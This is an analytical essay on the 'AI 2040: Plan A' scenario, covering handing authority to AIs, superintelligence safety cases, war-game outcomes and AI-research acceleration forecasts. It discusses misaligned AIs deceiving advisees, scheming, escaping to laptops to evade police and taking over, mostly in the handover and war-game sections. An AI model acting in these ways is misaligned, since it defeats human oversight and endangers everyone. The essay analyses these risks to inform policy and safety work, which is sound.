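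Forecasting is a good test of AI advisers because people can eventually check the forecasts against what happened. If an adviser gives each of 1,000 events a 70% chance, about 700 of them should happen. But a good record on elections and prices is weak evidence that an adviser's judgement on superintelligence is sound. That question comes up only once, and a misaligned adviser might forecast accurately for years before lying about superintelligence.

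These tools can also make the circularity worse. AIs would advise the public on how far to trust AIs, and an adviser skilled at explaining policy could use the same skill to manipulate people. Plan A expects published training records to make hidden biases easier to find. Voters could also compare advisers from several countries, although agreement among them would be weak evidence if they were all trained on the same data. AI forecasts of chip production or unemployment could safely influence policy much earlier than an AI's opinion on whether to end the pause.

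## Deciding when to resume and hand over authority

At the end of the pause, governments have to decide whether to give trusted AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and whether to allow superintelligence. In AI 2040: Plan A both happen in 2040, but a government could give AIs control of its missiles and still wait decades before letting AI become any more capable.

### What the AIs would control

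On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander splits government into a "sovereignty layer", which the AIs take over, and a "policy layer", which people keep. The American president and the Chinese leader would still run their countries from day to day, but the AIs would have the final say over anything that could wreck the deal or start a nuclear war. He reasons that once AIs are aligned, the remaining dangers (cheating, withdrawal from the deal, war) come from people.

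The safety case for a handover has to show that the AI deserves trust. It can't rest on control, because people can't overrule an AI that has the final say.

In Alexander's example of a coup, an American president loses an election, refuses to leave office and threatens to use nuclear weapons against anyone who interferes. But an aligned AI controls the missiles "and it says no". The table extends his principle to other orders the president might give.

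| The president's order | What the AI does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cut taxes or dismiss a minister | Nothing | This is policy, even if it is unwise |
| Launch a missile when nobody has attacked | Refuses | The AI has the final say over nuclear weapons |
| Launch a missile in reply to a confirmed nuclear attack | Probably allows it | If the AI always refused, an enemy could attack without fear |
| Switch off the monitors at American training sites | Refuses | This would break the deal |
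| Send robot soldiers to surround Congress | Depends on whether the handover covers the army | Alexander mentions only missiles |
| Stay in office while the courts disagree about who won | Unclear | The AI would have to interpret the Constitution |

The robot soldiers matter more than the missiles, because people who seize power in their own country usually use troops. The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed partly because soldiers were unwilling to storm the Russian parliament. Robots would not refuse such an order unless somebody had trained them to. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* warns that a whole military could in principle be aligned to a single person, and suggests restricting uses of AI that assist coups.

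One of the AI Futures Project's war games ended roughly this way. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers had aligned the AIs, but the American president became a dictator and made a deal with Xi Jinping to divide the world. A handover that covered missiles but not armed robots would still allow this outcome.

An AI that blocks coups would also protect whoever is already in power, which in China is the Communist Party. An AI trained to defend the existing government might treat a popular movement for elections as an attempted coup.

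### Why superintelligence needs stronger evidence

By 2040 in the scenario, people have spent about five years studying AIs at top-expert level. They could put an AI through thousands of simulated nuclear crises, compare its decisions with those of human experts, and look inside it for signs of hidden aims. Good results wouldn't prove the AI was safe, but they would be evidence about the same AI that would do the job.

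Evidence about a superintelligence has to cover AIs that don't exist yet. Alexander says AIs may become less aligned as they improve because they act more independently, scheme more coherently, have options unlike anything in their training, and may draw strange conclusions from what they have learned. No human expert would be good enough to check a superintelligence's decisions, so people would need a proof, or at least a theory that could predict how the AI would behave in situations nobody could test.

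The AI also has to pass its good qualities on. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap* says that Greenblatt describes a "Basin of Good Deference", which an AI is in if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make sure that its successors are better than itself in all three respects. An AI could guard missiles very well and still fail this test. If each generation had a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw, for example, the chance of at least one such flaw in 20 generations would be about 18%.

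A weakness of the higher standard is that the trusted AIs would largely decide when it had been met. Alexander would wait for as long as they said they needed. But if people had misjudged those AIs at the handover, a misaligned AI could announce that superintelligence was safe even if it wasn't. Governments would therefore be sensible to keep a veto over superintelligence, even after giving up the final say over missiles.

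### How long to wait

The scenario uses 2040, but the real date would depend on events. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group's modelling suggests the best length for the slowdown is close to ten years, but he wouldn't hold anyone in 2037 to a plan written in 2026. He would extend the pause if alignment looked doubtful, if people were frightened by the pace of change, or if the deal seemed likely to survive the next election. He would consider ending it sooner if many independent lines of evidence showed that the AIs were aligned and the next administration had already said it didn't want a pause.

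That last condition gives opponents of the deal a lot of influence. A candidate who promises to abandon the pause could make the current government accept weaker evidence, even before anyone votes.

The handover changes how long it makes sense to wait, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AIs are misaligned, and each year of research cuts that chance by a quarter. The first year lowers it by 5 percentage points, the second by 3.75 and the third by 2.8. The group estimates that the deal has about a 6.3% risk of failing each year. If a breakdown is half as bad as trusting misaligned AIs, each year of waiting adds the equivalent of about 3.2 points of misalignment risk. Waiting therefore makes sense for two years, after which the chance of misalignment is still 11%.

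Now suppose the handover goes well and trusted AIs reduce the chance of a breakdown to 0.2% a year. Each year of waiting then adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk. If the chance that a superintelligence would be misaligned again starts at 20%, it is worth waiting 14 years, until that chance is below 0.4%.

The inputs are invented, apart from the risk of the deal failing, but they show why Alexander can accept waiting until 2100 after a handover but not before one. With a 6.3% risk of failure each year, a deal that people enforced would have only about a 2% chance of lasting from 2040 to 2100. He adds that people will probably have conquered ageing by then, so fewer would die while waiting. The calculation also shows that the handover is the decision governments are more likely to rush, because they have to make it while waiting is still dangerous.

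Handing over authority does less to address covert projects, because the AIs don't oversee those projects' chips. According to a modelling estimate quoted under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a covert project has about a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level undetected before 2040. After that, hidden projects become easier. If a dangerous AI needs about a thousand chips in 2040 and that number keeps halving every year, a single chip will be enough by 2050. Waiting until 2100 would therefore require either a way to stop this trend or very thorough surveillance. AI auditors that reported only violations might make such surveillance more tolerable, but people would have to trust the auditors completely.

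### Whose values the AIs carry

In Alexander's account, researchers and the public spend part of the pause debating what AIs should be aligned to: government orders, the general will of humanity, or moral truths the AIs look for on their own. He expects each country either to give its AIs its own values or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then settle any conflicts by bargaining with one another.

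This choice determines whether the handover can stop a coup. An AI that always obeys its government will obey a president who is overthrowing the constitution. To refuse, it has to put something above the president's orders, such as the constitution. Governments would therefore have to agree to train AIs that might disobey them, which would be hard for American leaders to accept and even harder for Chinese leaders.

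Bargaining between AIs could prevent wars, since each side would know that the other's AI was honest. But the side with more computing power or weapons would presumably get better terms. Alexander also expects the bargaining to be "incomprehensible" to people, so they would have trouble judging whether a settlement was fair.

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which means acting on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. This would avoid locking in the opinions people hold in 2040. Another commenter replied that many people don't identify with who they might become after a thousand years of thought, and suggested that the AI ask what those future selves would do to help the present person, and act only where those selves agreed. This idea is attractive, but governments would find it hard to write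 into a treaty or verify.

### Who would have to agree

As with the capability limit, each government, rather than a world authority, would decide whether to hand over power to AIs. How much international agreement this needs depends on the power being handed over. The United States could give an AI a veto over American missiles without China's permission, and China might welcome it. Both countries would have to agree before AIs enforced the deal, because those AIs would have authority over both. Superintelligence needs the widest agreement, since one country's mistake could kill people everywhere.

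The two governments might study the same safety case and disagree about whether it is good enough. They would then have to bargain, as with earlier steps in capability. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it is "entirely reasonable" to doubt that anyone will be confident about alignment by then. He said this is why the plan lets governments extend the pause, and that "we're not forced to hand off to superintelligence."

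That answer works if the doubtful government can make the confident one wait. If American leaders thought they had solved alignment, they would see each further year of delay as lost benefits and pointless danger, and could come to see China's objection as a bargaining tactic. A rule banning superintelligence until both governments approve it would protect the more cautious side, but only while the deal lasted.

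Authority may also pass to AIs without anyone clearly deciding to hand it over. The alignment roadmap predicts that AI companies will let their AIs become too capable too soon, keep people nominally in charge, and end up deferring to the AIs because nobody can follow the AIs' work. It recommends a deliberate handoff of research instead. Governments could come to defer to AIs in the same way. If a president had approved every recommendation from an AI adviser for three years, an official handover would change little in practice.

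A reader of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* thinks people would have lost control long before 2040, because millions of brilliant AIs "will not remain within the bounds of your political order". Plan A relies on control measures and the wide spread of AI to prevent this. If these failed, the handover would only formalize the control AIs already had.

### Self-government and second thoughts

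An AI's veto limits what voters can choose, as a constitution does, but people interpret constitutions and later generations can amend them. The boundary between sovereignty and policy would also be hard to draw. By 2040 in the scenario, AIs and robots do nearly all the work, so a law about energy, factories or the army could affect the balance of computing power that the deal protects. The AIs could expand their own authority if they decided which laws counted as policy, but if the decision were left to the president, one who was planning a coup could classify the missiles as policy.

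Alexander answers that the AIs will leave policy to people because they are aligned. That justifies trusting them only if the alignment work succeeded, and it gives citizens no way to correct a mistake. One improvement would be to let the AI block a nuclear launch but never order one. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Requiring both a person's order and the AI's consent for a launch would fit that agreement better than giving an AI sole control.

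Making a handover reversible is difficult. If a president can cancel the AI's authority, anyone planning a coup will cancel it first. If nobody can cancel it, people are stuck with any error. A slow procedure might avoid the worst of both problems, such as requiring two votes in Congress a year apart, each with a two-thirds majority. That would be too slow for a coup but quick enough to correct a modest error. It would not help against an AI that was seriously misaligned and willing to ignore the vote.

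The deal's other safeguard, destroying the new data centres, would remove most of the computers that AIs run on. It doesn't solve this problem either, because AIs that enforced the deal might control the kill switches. People should probably keep some of those switches for themselves until they are ready to allow superintelligence. After that, they could undo very little without the superintelligence's consent.

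### After superintelligence

In the scenario's epilogue, superintelligences solve the philosophical problems that have solutions, then work with human governments to plan humanity's expansion into space. According to Alexander, the team kept this out of the main text because it feared that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the ending had alarmed many readers. Part of him wishes the group had left it out, but he also thinks people need to work out what they want from advanced AI.

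A supplement, the *Space Governance Plan*, proposes a way to divide the resources of space. As *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* describes it, people would receive claims that they could sell, possibly after a waiting period. One plan would reserve 10% of the resources for people who had behaved altruistically. Another would release the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. Rights would be universal, and settlers could not practise slavery or torture, although according to the supplement, defining those terms precisely may require a superintelligence.

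The critic says this future is better than at least 95% of the outcomes they expect, but objects to letting people sell their claims to galaxies. Rich people could buy up other people's galaxies and make today's inequality permanent. This would matter even if everyone were rich by present standards, because someone with the energy of a thousand galaxies could run their mind for about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The critic compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and a few owners took control.

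A reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post doubts that buyers could acquire more than a small minority of the claims, since there might not be enough money on Earth. That depends on the price. People who expect to live for a million years would want a lot for a galaxy, but people who don't believe they will ever use theirs might sell it for the price of a car. A long waiting period would give them time to find out what they owned. The critic would go further and ban sales altogether.

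The division could also affect how people behave before superintelligence arrives. The supplement warns that if people expect bargaining power to determine their share, they will compete for position instead of working together to reduce the danger. The critic thinks tradable claims have the same effect, because they reward anyone who gets rich first. Countries have a similar incentive. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points out that a country or company could use a temporary technological lead to grab unowned resources in the solar system.

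Equal shares wouldn't prevent people from locking in their beliefs forever. A religious believer could tell an AI to "keep me faithful", and others might do the same to prove their loyalty. A dictator could pressure citizens into settling wherever the government chose, and rule far more people than have ever lived on Earth. A defender of the plan replied that letting people live by different beliefs has worked better than fighting over them, and that few settlers would keep the same dogma for thousands of years. History supports the claim about tolerance more than the prediction about dogma, because no earlier society had AIs that could stop its beliefs from changing.

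*The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that people today are probably making moral errors as serious as slavery, and that settlers could spread those errors irreversibly across the universe. This is a good reason to release resources slowly, so that later generations can change the rules. The critic suggests first handing out only the resources within 1,000 light-years, then those in the next 1,000, and so on. Another reader pointed out that people could clone themselves to claim more in later rounds. The critic would count all of a person's clones as one person.

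## How likely the path is and whether its assumptions hold

Plan A's writers don't expect governments to follow it. In July 2026 they put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen, but he still thinks the alternatives are worse.

### What the two probabilities mean

The 5–20% is a guess at the chance that governments will agree to some deal that resembles the plan. The exact path, with a halt in 2029 and a handover in 2040, is much less likely. The 15% is the estimated chance that things would go terribly wrong even if governments did act.

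Multiplying the two gives a 1–3% chance that the world adopts the plan and suffers a catastrophe, and a 4–17% chance that it adopts the plan and avoids one. In the other 80–95% of cases, there is no deal. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not in a race. If the risk without a deal is 60%, for example, the overall risk is between 51% and 58%. So someone can strongly favour Plan A and still be very pessimistic, as Kokotajlo is.

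The difference between 15% and 60% overstates the benefit of the plan, because governments that managed to sign such a deal would probably be unusually competent and worried, and they would do better than average under Plan C too.

The 15% also looks low beside the group's other estimates. The supplement on the deal's decline gives a roughly 48% chance that the deal collapses or weakens seriously within ten years. Both figures can be right only if fewer than a third of those failures end in catastrophe, even if nothing else causes one. Yet a collapse would restart the race that Kokotajlo expects to end badly. The figures can still be consistent, because some of the 48% covers deals that only weaken, and destroying the new data centres is supposed to make a collapse less dangerous. But anyone who doubts that governments would destroy them should use a higher figure than 15%.

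### What a hundred war games can tell

The group has run roughly 100 games, but about 90 of them started with no deal, a few months before AIs could automate AI research. The games are therefore a weaker test of Plan A than the title of one interview chapter, "Playing out the Plan A scenario 100 times", suggests. Six or seven turns covered about a year. By the end, people had usually put superintelligent AIs in charge of so much that misaligned ones could easily take over. In one game, the AIs at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align the next generation and recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told them to go faster.

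Three or four games ran out of time at the same odd point, before anyone could see who won. Most of the world's data centres were off, and an international group was working out how to restart safely. The United States, China or both had a small covert project, and an escaped AI was moving between collections of laptops to avoid the police. The AI's escape had frightened governments into the shutdown in these games, but Plan A's main story has no escaped AI.

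The ten or so games that began with an informal agreement on something like Plan A went much better on average, but about three still ended badly, two in an AI takeover and one in a dictatorship. That is twice Kokotajlo's estimate of 15%, but if the true risk were 15%, ten games would still produce three or more failures about 18% of the time. The games also can't settle what the true risk is because whoever plays the AIs decides whether they are misaligned, so the players themselves supply the most important probability.

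Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI early on, and a branch of the scenario shows how this might happen. He ranks a breakdown of the deal second.

Besides having the United States regulate itself first, Kokotajlo would make it clearer which parts of the story are advice. The group had meant the supplement *Plan A Assumptions* to do this. As a rule of thumb, he treats everything except the main recommendations as a prediction. Some parts are both recommendation and prediction. For instance, the group recommends paying foreigners a dividend, but the small amount they get in the story is a prediction about politicians. Kokotajlo would pay them more, and eventually as much as Americans.

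He also said he would want a faster plan if a ten-year slowdown turned out to require simply trusting China not to take over the world. Larsen would like people to write scenarios that vary any of the assumptions in the supplement.

### How fast the dates move

The scenario assumes that without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030. The AI Futures Project is much less certain about the timing, and says that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years. The 2030 date was already late by Kokotajlo's forecast in July, when his median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

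In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave separate forecasts for an earlier milestone, the automated coder, which is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than give up AI for coding. The forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as they technically can.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
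|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who wrote the same scenario had median forecasts more than two years apart, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would take more than 44 years.

Their simplest model shows why, since reasonable inputs can move its date for the automated coder by a year and a half. The model takes the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtracts one, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's inputs were a present speed-up of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a speed-up of 20x for the automated coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the present speed-up is only 1.2x, the top of the range that METR measured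 in an earlier study, the date becomes May 2029. (METR thought that result was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.) If the speed-up is 2x but the doubling time is 3.5 months, the date is November 2027.

The group's view of the pace of AI progress has also changed direction more than once. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did, partly because it predicted less help from AI before that point. An early comparison of *AI 2027* with events, discussed by Second Thoughts, found that the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. By August the group thought progress was at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November it found the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario.

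### The evidence from Anthropic

Most of that last change came from one report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team compared the company's scores on an index of many benchmarks with the earlier trend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

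Doubling the pace is harder than it sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be:

1. AI improves through more compute and through better methods. AI assistance mainly affects the methods. If the two used to contribute equally, methods must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
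2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and compute for experiments hasn't grown faster, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, so four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After some months at the new pace, the necessary speed-up is perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold gain from AI, which is close to the tenfold figure. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

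Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They then tried several simple extrapolations, which put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to fit the 1.7x speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. They now see a 35–65% chance of top-expert-level AI before 2028.

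The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them start from the same company's figures. METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes models from all developers. The difference arises either because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which makes its recent gains look too big, or because other companies tune their models more to benchmarks. If the 1.4x is right and AI causes 80% of the gain, AI's contribution is about 1.3x, which is much less surprising. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

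### Other companies and a longer forecast

OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion but suggest a smaller effect. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company reported that when its agents were given tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46% unaided in October, compared with 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to customers.

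If all research consisted of such tasks and the agents took no human time on the 46% they finished, researchers would work at most 1.85 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up requires AIs to do 90% of the work. Agents can also help with tasks they don't finish, so 1.85 isn't a strict limit, but OpenAI's figures are hard to reconcile with Cotra's tenfold figure unless Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI.

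Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed its latest model's unusually high score to more compute and investment. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may describe different months or different models. But an interview is weaker evidence than measurements, so the October report deserves more weight until the company publishes new measurements.

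The fastest company matters more to a deal than the average one, because it takes only one company to start an intelligence explosion. But in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gave only about a 20% chance that an explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, the same year superintelligence arrives in Plan A after a decade of delay.

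### What a wrong date does to a 2029 deal

If the intelligence explosion starts before 2029, halting new training, as the deal in the scenario does, would not be enough. The deal lets existing AIs keep running, which is fairly safe as long as those AIs can't do AI research by themselves. But a company that trained a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027 would be allowed to go on running it, and inspectors could confirm that a site did no training while thousands of copies there designed the next AI. The two governments would therefore have to restrict existing AIs too, and find every copy. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the AI itself.

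The remedy is to start earlier, but a deal in 2027 without finished monitoring equipment would probably mean switching off data centres. Kokotajlo points out that with more foresight, governments could have avoided most of the disruption by requiring the equipment in new data centres.

If the intelligence explosion comes late, a deal has more time to fail first. At the failure rate that the group's estimate implies, and on Erdil's median, a deal signed in 2029 would have about an even chance of failing before AIs could automate everything. Companies would meanwhile have built the huge stock of compute that worries Davidson. Leaders who had made sacrifices for a deal and seen no danger would also be reluctant to sign another.

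### Ngo's selective optimism

Richard Ngo worked part-time as a consultant on the scenario, and the AI Futures Project asked him to publish his remaining objections alongside it. In *Selective optimism*, Ngo calls AI 2040 an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a recommendation. He says it shows how the parts of a good future could fit together, but readers can't tell whether something was left out because it is undesirable or because it is implausible.

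Ngo's main example is the handover. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and AIs take over important powers in 2040. Ngo wants the handover to go far more slowly, because most people couldn't understand such a change in two years, let alone consent to it. He also doubts that anyone, including people who want faster AI, would choose five centuries of scientific progress in five years. Presenting that pace as the cautious option could make slower options seem politically impossible. He advised removing every date after the deal.

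Most people will take the title "AI 2040: Plan A" to mean that AIs should be in charge by 2040. Plan A answers that the pause can last as long as necessary, which clarifies the intent but doesn't address how people will read the title.

Ngo also objects to treating a race between the United States and China as the natural state of affairs. He expects AI to disrupt both countries internally well before superintelligence. Republicans already fear censorship by technology companies and Democrats fear the power of those companies' owners, while China's leaders care above all about stability. Governments that fear what AI will do at home might slow down even if they don't trust each other. Ngo argues that even during the Cold War, American politics was full of conflict over civil rights and Vietnam, and the country never reorganised itself to race as hard as it could. He worries that assuming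 hostility helps create it, and that leaders could use a deal imposed from the top to strengthen their power at home.

This is a good argument for domestic rules, which Kokotajlo now wants first, but a weaker one against verification. Two cautious governments would each still want to know whether the other was being cautious, and Ngo accepts that a highly verifiable treaty may eventually be necessary.

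The third objection is that Plan A accepts a sharp takeoff too uncritically. Ngo thinks that someone shown today's benchmark scores ten or twenty years ago would have expected AI to have transformed politics, science and office work by now. Measured abilities have risen much faster than effects on the world, and anyone who predicts an explosion should explain why that gap will close. He suggests three possible causes:

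- AIs may rely on memorisation more than people do, so they look more general than they are.
- The slowest steps in putting AI to use may hold back the rest.
- Many clever researchers may fail to build on each other's work, as in psychology, where decades of effort led to a crisis over results that nobody could reproduce.

Ngo's median forecast is that in 10 to 20 years, controlling AI will matter about as much as controlling the American or Chinese military does today.

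Kokotajlo was "very unsympathetic" to the charge of being uncritical. He has published many forecasts of AI's effects since 2021 and says they have been fairly accurate overall. They overestimated AI persuasion, but AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. He also argues that using AI to speed up AI research has a real effect, probably the most important one. The group's August model accounts for one source of delay by assuming that a company must train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely.

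Events since July have favoured Kokotajlo's view. AIs have made major mathematical discoveries, and METR's report is evidence of the effect he had in mind. But METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, where memorisation would help most, so Ngo's first explanation could still be right. A better test would be whether AIs can choose which research to do, because nobody can score those choices quickly.

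### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who is usually very optimistic about technology, makes a more quantitative objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that the feedback would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

In a simplified model, an advance makes AIs better by one unit, those AIs find further improvements worth *r* units, those lead to *r*² more, and so on. Progress sustains itself if *r* is 1 and explodes if *r* is above 1. If the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, *r* is between 0.1 and 0.2. The total improvement is then 1 ÷ (1 − *r*), or 1.11 to 1.25 units, so feedback adds at most a quarter to what people would achieve without it.

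Naam thinks the loop is weak because real research is harder than benchmarks, each improvement takes exponentially more resources, and ideas get harder to find. Better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace. He still expects very rapid progress, and says he could be wrong because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The day after his essay appeared, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, as Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*.

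Naam also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published less than six weeks later, weakens that claim but doesn't refute the rest. METR and Naam could both be right if Anthropic doubled its pace and then stayed there. Cotra's calculation includes Naam's point about ideas, because in it researchers need more and more help from AI just to hold the doubled pace. The disagreement is about whether that help will grow quickly enough to raise the pace again. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Naam's estimate will be very hard to defend if the speed-up reaches three or four times by late 2027, but if it is still about two, the group will probably have to move its dates again.

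### What is worth doing if progress is gradual

Several readers of Astral Codex Ten wanted more in the plan about a world where self-improvement stalls. One asked whether the capability limit is a ceiling or a brake. In Plan A it is mainly a ceiling, so if AI improves more slowly than the agreed schedule, the limit never restricts development and has little downside.

Most of the plan's measures that would be useful however fast AI develops are cheap. Kokotajlo's list for the next year or two includes tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, making companies publish the principles they train their AIs to follow, and hiring experts who can test AIs for the government. A RAND strategy designed for uncertainty about the pace of AI, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, recommends much the same: visibility into compute, technology for verifying agreements, and regulators who understand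 AI. Controls on misbehaving AIs and better security against theft would also help with today's models.

Other parts of the plan would be expensive mistakes if no intelligence explosion is coming. The plan would halt training for six months, put data centres where a rival can destroy them, and make companies lose their trade secrets, all to guard against something that wasn't going to happen. Bans on new methods could also delay useful tools. One reader doubted that a halt ten years ago would have spared the research behind AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. Governments could also use the search for hidden chips as an excuse to raid anyone they disliked.

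A compromise also can't remove the conflict over how widely to spread AI. People who see AI as a normal technology argue that keeping it in few hands may help against a superintelligence but concentrates markets, while spreading it widely has the opposite effects. Plan A avoids some of the market concentration by letting dozens of companies catch up, but small companies would still have to train at licensed sites and buy permits, which would probably favor large ones.

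Governments could make the burdensome parts of the plan conditional. One sceptical reader promised to support some kind of international agreement if AI pushed economic growth above 10% a year or put more than 20% of workers out of a job. Those are reasonable signs that AI has transformed the economy, but they would probably come too late to prevent an intelligence explosion, because AIs could automate AI research long before they could do most other work.

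The speed of AI research is a better trigger. Anthropic's safety policy already has such a threshold, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic has said it may soon reach this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. A government that wanted to use such a threshold would need the relevant figures from every leading company, including the figures Anthropic redacted. It could require companies to report them now, years before it had to decide on a halt.
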